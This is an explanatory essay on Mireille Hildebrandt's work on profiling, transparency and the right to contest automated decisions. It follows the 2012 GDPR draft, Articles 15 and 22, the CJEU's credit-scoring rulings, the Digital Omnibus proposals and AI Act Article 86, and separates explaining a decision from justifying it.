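# Mireille Hildebrandt on transparency, explanation and the right to contest automated decisions

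## Invisible profiling and the transparency right Hildebrandt identified in 2012

Mireille Hildebrandt is a Dutch legal scholar and philosopher who writes about how automated decisions affect the rule of law. She tried cultural anthropology before switching to law at Leiden, and wrote her doctorate in Rotterdam on the philosophy of criminal law, according to a biography at the analyst firm KuppingerCole. She later held a part-time chair in computer science at Radboud University in Nijmegen and a research chair at Vrije Universiteit Brussel. LSTS, a research group there on law, science and technology, now lists her as emeritus professor on its *Members* page.

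Hildebrandt's central claim is that people need practical means to contest the decisions that machines make about them. An explanation of how a machine reached its output is valuable to the extent that it helps people do this. She works mostly with European law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. The GDPR gives rights to the "data subject", the person whose data someone processes, and puts duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. But people cannot use these rights to contest a decision without knowing that it exists.

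### How profiling reaches a person

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness or health. A web shop, for example, might let some customers pay by invoice after delivery. It records the hour of each order, the payment method, the customer's date of birth and whether the customer paid. Software then searches these records for features that correlate with non-payment. Suppose it finds that 2 in 100 customers overall fail to pay, but 6 in 100 of those who order after midnight do. That correlation becomes a profile. When a new customer checks out at one in the morning, the software matches the order to the profile and leaves the invoice option off the checkout page.

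The percentages are invented, but the data points come from *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (Hildebrandt, 2019), where Hildebrandt discusses a shop that refuses credit for an online sale. The customer sees an ordinary checkout page and doesn't know that other people had a choice she lacks, so she has no reason to complain. She did nothing to earn the refusal, since the shop found the pattern in other people's orders. On these numbers, 94 of every 100 midnight customers would have paid.

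Hildebrandt (2006) wrote in *Profiling* that profiling "is not about data but about knowledge". Software produces this knowledge inductively, by generalising from many past cases, and someone then applies it to the next one. She already argued in that article that if decisions affecting people's lives rest on such knowledge, citizens need access to it and the legal and technical tools to anticipate and contest what others do with it.

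In *Who is Profiling Who?*, Hildebrandt (2009) used the term "invisible visibility" for a situation in which people's lifestyles, health risks and earning capacity are visible to whoever holds their profiles, but the people themselves cannot see that anyone is looking. She thought that both the law and the design of the technology lacked a remedy.

### What access to one's own data leaves out

Data protection law lets people ask what data a controller holds about them, correct mistakes and in some cases demand deletion. Suppose the midnight customer asks for her data, and the shop sends back her name, address, date of birth and order history, all of it accurate. She has nothing to correct, and the file does not include the pattern that led the shop to withhold the invoice option.

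This gap follows from how the law defines personal data. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR, which the Council of the European Union's *Comparative table* (2012) sets beside the older law, defined it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A correlation across a hundred thousand orders does not relate to any particular person. Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, makes the same point about machine learning on large datasets, where neither the input data nor the results need be personal data. Luminate's *The Data Delusion*, a 2020 paper on collective harms, goes further, arguing that other people's data now affect a person more than data about that person do.

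That last claim is hard to measure, and the argument about definitions also has a weakness. The pattern may be nobody's personal data, but if the shop stores a label such as "high risk" beside the customer's name, that label relates to her, and on an ordinary reading of the definition she could ask for it. She would learn little from the label, though, without the rule that classes a midnight order as high risk, and a shop that only adapts its page may not store a label.

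Sharing less data does not solve the problem either, because the time of an order and the payment method are enough to trigger the profile. Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops, a law professor at Tilburg, examined the consequences in a 2010 Modern Law Review article, *The Challenges of Ambient Law and Legal Protection in the Profiling Era*. Data protection had relied heavily on data minimisation, the principle that controllers should collect no more data than they need. Hildebrandt and Koops argued that people also need tools that make profiling transparent to them, and that lawmakers should have legal protection built into the technology itself, an idea they called ambient law.

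### What the 1995 Directive gave and the 2012 draft added

The law in force at that time, the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, contained a rule on profiling. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision that produced legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if the decision rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Exceptions covered certain contracts and decisions that a law authorised, with safeguards. Article 12 let a person obtain the data a controller was processing about them and any available information about where the data came from. It also let them know the "logic involved" in automatic processing, at least for the decisions that Article 15 covered.

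So a right to something like an explanation existed on paper from 1995. But it was part of the right of access, which people had to exercise by making a request, and people who don't know they are being profiled have no reason to make one. Articles 10 and 11 of the Directive listed what controllers had to tell people without being asked, such as the controller's identity and the purposes of the processing, but the list did not include automated decisions.

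The Commission published its replacement, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), on 25 January of that year. Article 20 of the draft carried over the old rule on automated decisions, now under the word "measure", and widened its description of profiling to the analysis or prediction of such things as a person's economic situation, location, health and preferences. Two additions matter for Hildebrandt's argument:

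- Under draft Article 15, a person who asked for access would learn the "significance and envisaged consequences" of the processing, at least for Article 20 measures.
- Under draft Article 20(4), where the law allowed such a measure, the controller had to disclose unasked that processing for it existed, and what effects it envisaged for the data subject.

The second addition covers customers who never think to ask. Members of the European Parliament kept it during the negotiations, and a compromise text available from the digital rights group EDRi still requires information on "the existence of processing" and "the envisaged effects".

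Draft Article 15 also no longer listed the logic involved in profiling among the information people could obtain. The logic was mentioned only in a recital, one of the non-binding explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles. The draft available to Hildebrandt in 2012 therefore gave people a right to learn what profiling might do to them, but no enforceable right to learn how it worked. The final GDPR covers both the logic and the consequences.

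### The 2012 chapter

Her response was a short chapter in the *Digital Enlightenment Yearbook 2012* (2012), the first yearbook of the Digital Enlightenment Forum, a group that had grown out of a European advisory board on trust in the information society. The preface suggests that the digital era may need new types of rights, and mentions that some sympathetic readers suspected the Forum's founders of fighting imaginary enemies. Another chapter discusses whether people should learn afterwards that the state has tapped their phone or put surveillance software on their computer, a problem similar to Hildebrandt's but involving the police instead of a shop.

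*The Dawn of a Critical Transparency Right for the Profiling Era* (Hildebrandt, 2012) discusses profiling in the context of "ambient intelligence", the vision of homes, shops and streets full of networked sensors that adjust to people without waiting for a command. In the abstract, Hildebrandt notes that industry and the Commission were both investing huge sums in it. Such an environment has to monitor and profile people in real time because it adapts to them in real time. The web shop's missing invoice option is a small example. In the full vision, profiles would also be used to adjust prices, heating, insurance and the news.

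She examines how this kind of profiling, including the opportunities it offers, affects two things, one of which is individual autonomy. In her 2019 article, she worries that profiling rearranges the options a person's environment presents before the person chooses among them. The inference behind the rearrangement can have this effect even if it is wrong, as long as someone believes it and acts on it. For example, midnight customers lose the option to pay by invoice even if the shop is wrong about them.

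The other is what the abstract calls "refined discrimination". The 2009 chapter suggests what she means, since it warns that profiles of health risk or earning capacity make sophisticated social sorting possible. Outsiders can notice when a clerk turns away customers of one ethnic group. The pattern is much harder to notice when software sorts people by combinations of small features, some of which correlate with ethnicity or sex, and each person turned away sees only their own screen.

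Hildebrandt concludes that traditional data protection is ineffective against profiling and that the draft regulation could do better. She calls the right to know the potential consequences of being profiled the draft's "most revolutionary change". Much of the attention in 2012 went to two other new rights in the draft, the right to be forgotten (which lets people demand the deletion of their data) and the right to data portability (which lets them take their data to a competing service).

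The midnight customer's case helps explain the ranking of the three rights. If she has her old orders deleted, the correlation remains, and her next late order will match it again. If she moves her data to a rival shop, the rival can run the same analysis. Both rights apply to her own data, which did not produce the profile. But if the first shop has to tell her that customers who order at night may lose the option to pay later, she can respond without understanding the statistics. She can order in the morning, go elsewhere, object that her hours reflect a night-shift job, or ask a consumer organisation whether night workers as a group are losing out.

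Koops took a similar and perhaps more radical position soon afterwards. The chapter *On Decision Transparency* proposes making the decision itself transparent, regardless of how the controller collected and mined the data. This would spare regulators much of the work of tracing data through a system. Hildebrandt continued to focus on the profile, for a sociological reason.

### Anticipating how others anticipate us

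In her 2013 chapter *Profile transparency by design?*, Hildebrandt defines due process broadly, as the effective ability to contest decisions that significantly affect one's life. To contest such a decision, a person must know about it and be able to foresee its impact. She connects this to "double contingency", a concept from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann.

A village shop illustrates the idea. A customer who wants to buy on credit has some notion of what the shopkeeper looks for and behaves accordingly. The shopkeeper knows this and allows for it. Each anticipates what the other expects of them, and neither can be sure. Hildebrandt does not treat this uncertainty as a defect. People misunderstand one another, correct the misunderstanding and arrive at new meanings, and in her account a person's sense of self develops through the same exchange.

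In the web shop, only the software can still predict the other side. It uses thousands of past orders to predict what the customer will do, but she has no information from which to predict how it will respond. She does not know that she is making an impression, so she cannot correct a false one or present herself differently. Information about the consequences of profiling restores some of this ability, because she can learn from it how the shop will interpret her behaviour, which she cannot learn from a copy of her order history.

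Hildebrandt did not think a notice on a website would be enough for this, and her 2013 chapter calls for profile transparency in the digital infrastructure itself. She acknowledges that transparency can never be complete and that people can absorb only so much. She compares the right balance to clair-obscur, the painter's technique of lighting some parts of a scene and leaving others dark. Her 2019 article mentions a more practical device, "counter profiling", in which people use machine learning themselves to infer what others may be inferring about them.

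In 2019 Hildebrandt warned that people who depend too much on computational decisions may internalise the machine's logic and shrink to fit it. This raises a difficulty for the argument for a transparency right, because knowing the consequences of profiling can speed that process up. A customer who learns that night orders count against her may stop ordering at night. The knowledge protects her only if she can also use it to make the shop change, so people need a right to contest as well as a right to transparency.

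Others doubt that transparency achieves much even then. Hoepman (2018), in *Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)*, points out that it depends on having enough experts who are motivated to investigate. This objection is strongest against disclosures of how a system works. A plain statement of consequences takes less expertise to understand, although an expert may still have to check whether it is true. Hoepman's essay and Vedder's both appeared in a volume that Hildebrandt co-edited.

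The draft's wording was a more immediate problem. Its new duties were firm only for measures that were based solely on automated processing and had legal or otherwise significant effects. A refusal of credit might qualify, but ambient intelligence consists largely of smaller adjustments, such as reordered search results or a different advertisement, which usually would not.

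## What Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR give a person who wants to object

Like the 2012 draft, the final GDPR applies its special rules on automated decisions only when software decides alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Someone whose case doesn't meet both conditions can still ask for her data and, in some cases, object to the processing, but she has no right to contest the result as an automated decision.

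### The ban, its exceptions and the right to contest

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to an automated decision. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

Recital 71, which is not binding, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The midnight customer's loss of the option to pay by invoice is close to that example. The shop could reply that she has lost very little because she can still pay by card. If that fails, it will probably rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, arguing that nobody is on duty at one in the morning to check her order.

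A controller that relies on a contract or on consent has to offer the safeguards in Article 22(3). At a minimum, the person can express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human at the company intervene. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which may differ from those in Article 22(3). In 2019 Hildebrandt wrote that the GDPR could provide "effective and practical rights" against machine learning systems that define people too rigidly.

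The practical value of the right to contest depends on how an objection is handled, which the GDPR leaves open. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and should look at all the relevant data. A shop whose reviewer meets both conditions and then repeats the refusal may well have complied.

### What the controller has to tell

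To contest the refusal, the customer needs to know what led to it. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask whether an automated decision exists and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give her the same information without being asked, as Hildebrandt had wanted in 2012.

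Article 12 requires the controller to use clear and plain language, keep the information concise and intelligible, and answer a request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. The recital repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and its use of the word started a long academic dispute. Under the same recital, controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

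### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, opened the debate with a 2016 draft paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought the explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the prediction. This was a hard technical problem for many machine learning models, and they presented it as an opportunity for computer scientists.

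Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They separated an account of how a system works in general, which a company can give before any decision, from an account of why it decided one case as it did, which can only come afterwards. In their view the GDPR guaranteed only the general account. They had three grounds:

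- The recital does not bind anyone, and the European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding article, where it did not survive the negotiations.
- Articles 13 and 14 require the information when the controller obtains the data, at which point there is usually no decision to explain.
- Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles and speaks of "envisaged" consequences, which looks forward to future decisions.

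The point about timing is weaker for Article 15 than for the other two, because a person can make an access request after the decision. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles emphasized the word "meaningful". They argued that the information has to mean something to the data subject, who usually has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must at least help her exercise her rights, including the right to contest.

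In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would help people much, even if it existed. The right would cover few decisions, the explanations that computer scientists can produce may not be the ones people want, and individuals seldom have the time or expertise to act on them. They expected more from duties on companies, such as impact assessments before a system goes into use.

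In *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2023), Hildebrandt writes that "too much ink has been spilt" on whether the right to an explanation exists. She prefers the argument of Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, whose *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2018) reads the articles together with the recital and the regulators' guidelines. As Hildebrandt summarises it, people must get enough information to contest the decision without having to take a course in computer science. She adds that her own 2012 chapter and an early version of Emre Bayamlıoğlu's *The Right to Contest Automated Decisions Under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022) had made this argument. Bayamlıoğlu's article starts from the right to contest and works back to the transparency that it requires.

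On this reading, it largely stops mattering whether the explanation is due before or after the decision. Article 22(3) is binding and lets a person contest a particular decision. A general brochure about credit scoring is not enough to do that, so the person is entitled to information about their own case, whatever that information is called. The argument does not rely on Recital 71, so the recital's weakness does not affect it.

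The test does not settle how much information a person needs, because that depends on the objection. A customer who suspects that her date of birth is wrong needs to see her data. If she thinks the shop gives too much weight to the hour of her order, she needs to know its weight, and if she suspects discrimination, she needs to know how the system treats other people. The test also does not resolve Edwards and Veale's doubt about whether people would use the information at all.

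Hildebrandt also traces explainable machine learning, the branch of computer science that tries to make models intelligible, to the legal duty, and suggests that the duty led to a research community on fair and accountable computing. The law certainly encouraged that work, but computer scientists had been running workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning since 2014, two years before Goodman and Flaxman's draft.

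### How the Court of Justice has ruled

The EU Court of Justice has since decided two cases on credit scoring that settle much of the dispute. In the first, SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and it did not.

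On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

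It is still uncertain how much a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply to the agency. A bank that treats the score as one of ten factors, and sometimes overrides it, could argue that the ruling does not apply.

In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose meaningful information about the logic, and the firm objected that this would expose a trade secret. An Austrian court found that the firm had told CK too little, and the parties then disputed whether that finding was enforceable.

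On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. The controller has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

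If Article 22 covers her case, the midnight customer could therefore learn that the hour of her order counted against her and that she would have been offered the invoice option again had she ordered in the afternoon. This would help her more than the copy of her order history, which is accurate but useless to her.

The Court held that a controller that invokes trade secrets must give the contested material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. It also found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

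In its 2025 ruling, the Court largely agreed with Hildebrandt. Like her, it explained the right to information by its purpose, which in these cases is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). It also rejected answers that only an expert could follow. The similarity does not show that her work influenced the Court, since both arguments start from the same article.

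Hildebrandt's standard and the Court's procedure differ on secrecy. By Hildebrandt's standard, a person must receive enough information to contest the decision, but under the Court's procedure an authority may see the decisive material while she does not. She then depends on officials to notice a flaw that she would have noticed herself. The ruling also concerns how the mechanism treated CK's data, and a company can explain that completely without giving any legal reason for the refusal. The debate over the meaning of Article 15 had practical stakes, even if scholars made it more complicated than necessary. Companies could give vague answers while the meaning was in doubt, and CK's case had to pass through several courts and authorities before the question was settled.

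### Who has to prove what

Hildebrandt also links the right to information to the burden of proof. Suppose an insurance company's software rejects an application and the applicant sues. In private law, the person who brings a claim normally has to prove it, but the applicant knows almost nothing about how the insurer decided. According to Hildebrandt, the GDPR "reverses the burden of proof" wherever someone processes personal data, because the controller needs a legal ground and must be able to demonstrate that it respects the principles of data protection. The right to information adds an explanation, which may give the applicant evidence of unlawful bias.

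For claims under the GDPR itself, she is largely right. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies. The Court of Justice applied this in December 2023 (C-340/21), after people whose data had leaked in a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency sued for compensation. The Court held that the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. Claimants still have to prove that they suffered damage, so even there the burden of proof shifts only in part.

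The GDPR does not oblige a shop to sell on credit or an insurer to take a customer. Even when the shop can prove that it had a legal ground, collected no more data than it needed and offered a human review, the midnight customer still has no right under the GDPR to pay by invoice. If she thinks a contract or national consumer law gives her that right, contract or consumer law determines who must prove it.

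Under the EU's equality directives, which are older than the GDPR, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that there was none. Secrecy has long made the first step difficult. In Danfoss (1989) the Court of Justice held that if an employer's pay system was opaque and women showed that they earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. But in Meister (2012) the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, though national courts could take a complete refusal to disclose into account.

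Under Article 15(1)(h), a rejected applicant can obtain facts that were previously unavailable to her. If the insurer's answer shows that part-time work lowers the score, and far more women than men work part-time, she can begin to build a sex discrimination case. She usually also needs figures on how the system treats women and men as groups, but the insurer does not have to include them when it explains her own result.

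The reversal of the burden of proof might carry over by one route. The GDPR requires processing to be lawful and fair, and the controller has to demonstrate that as well. A claimant could argue that a discriminatory profile is unfair processing, and so make the insurer prove under data protection law that the processing was fair. That would be a claim for breach of the GDPR, with the GDPR's remedies, and it would not force the insurer to grant the policy. Outside data protection law, then, Hildebrandt's claim holds in a weaker form, in which the applicant gains evidence but the other law still determines who bears the burden of proof.

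The Court has made that evidence easier to get. In a German case (C-307/22, October 2023), a patient wanted a copy of their dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist. The Court held that people need not give reasons for an access request, and that a controller cannot refuse one because the person is considering a lawsuit.

### Proposals to change the rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating document of 20 February, reproduces the Commission's version of Article 22. That version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing conditions holds. It would also widen the contract exception, which would apply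 "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone.

The new opening changes little in substance, since the Court of Justice already read the article as a ban with exceptions in SCHUFA. The contract clause would change more. The midnight customer can currently argue that automation was not necessary, because a clerk could have checked her order the next morning, but that argument would fail under the Commission's wording. The proposal was meant to preserve her right to contest, but it was carelessly drafted. It moved the exceptions from the second paragraph of Article 22 to the first and left Article 22(3) unchanged, so the safeguards are still attached to exceptions listed in the second paragraph.

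Governments at first resisted the rewrite of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the February text deleted it and left the article as it was, which the digital rights group welcomed. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise of 21 May, includes a rewrite. It again uses the phrase "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, and repairs the cross-reference by restating the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest. Its recital keeps the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision even though a human could take it. The May text would therefore preserve a person's means of contesting a decision but remove one of the grounds for doing so.

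Another amendment affects people who use the right of access to gather evidence. The Commission proposed that controllers could refuse requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A customer preparing a discrimination claim might fit that description, despite what the Court said about the dental patient. The Council of the EU's February text limited this ground for refusal to cases where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. Its May text kept that condition but added a new example of an excessive request to the recital, one made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a company facing a lawsuit will probably quote.

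The May text was a draft. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, but that talks can begin only when Parliament has its own position. Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate and that Parliament's position is due in February. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording as of December 2026.

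### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

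Article 86 covers cases that Article 22 misses, because it does not require that software decide alone. It would apply when a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan. But it covers only listed uses of AI, applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and does not include a right to contest the decision. By Hildebrandt's standard that omission is serious, since the person who receives the explanation must rely on some other law to challenge the decision.

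It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amendment to the AI Act took effect, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes as the part of the omnibus that moved the Act's deadlines. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft applied the delay to the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets the duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on what counts as a high-risk system, and a bank can argue that no credit scoring system does until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

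## Why explaining a decision does not justify it

A company can give the full and honest explanation that the Court of Justice requires and still have made an unlawful decision. Hildebrandt therefore separates explanation from justification. An explanation describes how a system reached its output, in terms of causes, logic or statistics. A justification consists of the reasons that make a decision lawful, however the decision-maker reached it. She thinks people often overlook the difference because computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "justification".

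### Causes, reasons and the judge's breakfast

Computer scientists explain a credit score by finding what produced it, such as which features lowered it and how much each one counted. Hildebrandt classes this as a search for causes. Lawyers sometimes need causes too, for example when a court must decide whether a driver's mistake led to an injury. But to decide whether an act was lawful, they need reasons, and only those that the applicable legal norms allow. A lender might find that people of one ethnic group default slightly more often. That would explain why its model rejects them, and rejecting them might even make commercial sense, but EU law does not accept the higher default rate as a reason for doing so.

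Her main example is a judge who explains a murder conviction by a broken marriage, a bad breakfast and weariness of listening to defendants. These may be the real causes of the verdict, but they do not justify it. Unless the judge also has legally valid reasons to convict, a court of appeal will overturn the verdict. The same applies to software. In her 2019 article, Hildebrandt argues that an algorithm's predictive accuracy cannot support a conviction, even if everyone understands how the algorithm works.

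A sceptic could reply that a judge who decides a case in a bad mood can still write a respectable judgment afterwards. Hildebrandt answers that legal reasons restrict what a judge can decide, whatever the mood. This answer works well where the evidence points clearly one way. But where good legal reasons exist for both outcomes, the judge's mood could decide the case, and the written judgment would not show it.

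### The objection that people are opaque too

Defenders of automated decisions often argue that it is unfair to ask more of machines than of humans, who are biased and whose real reasons for their decisions nobody knows. Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that several philosophers have made a similar case against the right to explanation. These philosophers object to a double standard, because the right demands more transparency than companies and public bodies normally provide.

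Hildebrandt replies that the validity of a conviction has always depended on legal reasons, not on a description of what went on in the judge's brain. Courts can demand the same reasons when software is involved, so she is not setting a stricter standard for machines. The reply is convincing for decisions that need legal reasons anyway. It is less convincing for a company that owes nobody reasons, since a clerk who refuses credit on a hunch may not have to give any either.

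Treating human and automated decisions equally may also require different tools for examining them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that lawyers can cross-examine a human decider but not software. People may therefore need a right to test software with altered inputs, which they would not need against a person.

### What public bodies and companies owe

A public body must always justify its actions. Under the legality principle, it may act only within the powers that the constitution and legislation give it, so a tax office that imposes a fine must be able to name the rule that allows the fine. This duty does not depend on the GDPR, and it applies whether an official or a computer selected the taxpayer.

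Hildebrandt argues that companies must be able to justify their decisions as lawful, even though the legality principle does not bind them. She cites Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with" European and national law. Because the freedom comes with this condition, she rejects the view that private law by default allows everything it has not declared unlawful. A bank, for instance, has discretion over loans but must respect principles such as reasonableness and legitimate expectations. In Italy, according to Sarra (2020) in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, a bank can be liable if it breaks off negotiations without justification after the applicant had good grounds to expect the loan.

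It is hard to base a duty on Article 16, though, because it grants companies a freedom and leaves the limits to other laws. Having to obey the law is also different from owing someone reasons. A tax office has to point to a rule that permits its decision, while a company can usually make any decision the law doesn't forbid.

Hildebrandt's own example of an online seller that refuses credit shows how little this may require. She calls the seller's data points, such as date of birth and hour of purchase, trivial, but accepts that freedom of contract may justify the refusal if there is no reason to suspect prohibited discrimination. A customer refused credit on a midnight purchase could therefore receive a complete explanation that shows the seller acted lawfully.

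Freedom of contract also has limits. Hildebrandt lists consumer, competition, financial services and insurance law, any of which may restrict price differences or require a company to give reasons for a refusal. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, is a recent example. If a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically, the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review. The directive also bans discrimination in credit on the grounds listed in the Charter, which include age, although lenders may still offer different conditions for objective reasons. A customer's date of birth may therefore matter more than it seems to. But the directive exempts some short, interest-free payment delays that sellers grant directly, and the midnight customer's invoice could be one of them.

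### What an explanation is still good for

An explanation can be evidence that a decision was unjustified. A defendant who learns that a judge is biased can ask for a different judge. Hildebrandt wants the right to explanation to help people similarly challenge software as biased or unreliable.

People can use an explanation like this only if they notice the bias in it. An experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) suggests that this is hard. Each participant made eight predictions with the help of a discriminatory model. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people noticed problems with race or gender, more than in the other two groups, "Model" and "Everything". Only three participants, one from each group, partly understood which information mattered most to the model.

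Two other experiments had more encouraging results, but neither involved people contesting decisions about themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made simulated parole decisions without help, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an account of its fairness, in varying order. The fairness explanations made their decisions fairer, but the researchers had simulated those explanations with a random number generator. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found in a sample of 4,250 participants that people think public decisions are fairer when they come with reasons. Giving reasons could therefore also lead people to accept decisions they have good grounds to contest.

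Finding a bias does not settle what to do about it. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, criticise research on explainable AI for paying too little attention to whether a bias comes from the system or reflects inequality in society. The distinction matters because engineers may be able to fix the system but not the inequality.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, proposed a practical alternative with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change, and the company does not have to reveal how the model works. The lawyers Moerel and Storm, in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of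 50,000 euros who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at 60,000. Software typically finds such explanations by searching for the smallest changes to the applicant's data that would change the output.

Hildebrandt welcomes the idea because it gives people something to act on, but she questions who should have to act. Wachter and her co-authors wanted to tell people "what would need to change in order to receive a desired result". Hildebrandt points out that this could be the applicant's behaviour, but it could also be the model or the people who train it. The midnight customer could start shopping in the afternoon, or she could reply that the shop should stop considering what time she shops.

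Huang and Grote show why these two responses need different information. They use "recourse" for advice that helps a person get a better decision next time, and "contestability" for information that gives her a basis for demanding that the current decision be revoked. In one of their examples, a company rejects Kenji for a job he would have got with one more year of experience, and would also have got if he were white. If the company tells him only about the experience, he will go and gain more of it without learning what he needs to know to contest the rejection.

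Checking every relevant counterfactual soon requires many tests. A woman who is not white might still have been rejected if she had been a white woman or a man who is not white, but invited to an interview if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of features as well as single ones. With *n* suspect features, each either changed or left alone, there are 2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals to test, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote would instead let people put a limited number of questions to the model themselves, with a case worker's help. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or extract other people's data, but a person may run out of questions before finding the problem.

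Even an explanation that reveals something suspicious may not be enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine an applicant who discovers that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This odd result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people with data similar to hers, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her.

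### Others who put justification first

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, agree with Hildebrandt that the debate about a right to explanation has focused on the wrong thing. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a wheel came off her car and finds a report on the forces and molecules involved in the crash. The report may be accurate, but she wants Ford to justify why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car. Similarly, Facebook could let users change their recorded sex or location and see how their News Feed changes. They would learn how those details affect the ranking, but not why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement.

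But Hildebrandt asks for the legal reasons behind a decision about a person, while Gillis and Simons want companies to justify the design of the whole system to regulators with real powers. They turn to regulators because individuals often struggle even with simple disclosures and because bias may show only in aggregate figures. This is a serious objection to relying on the midnight customer, who sees only one checkout page. Hildebrandt partly answers it by pointing to Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people mandate a non-profit organisation to act for them. An organisation with many mandates could compare cases, though it would still need people to come forward.

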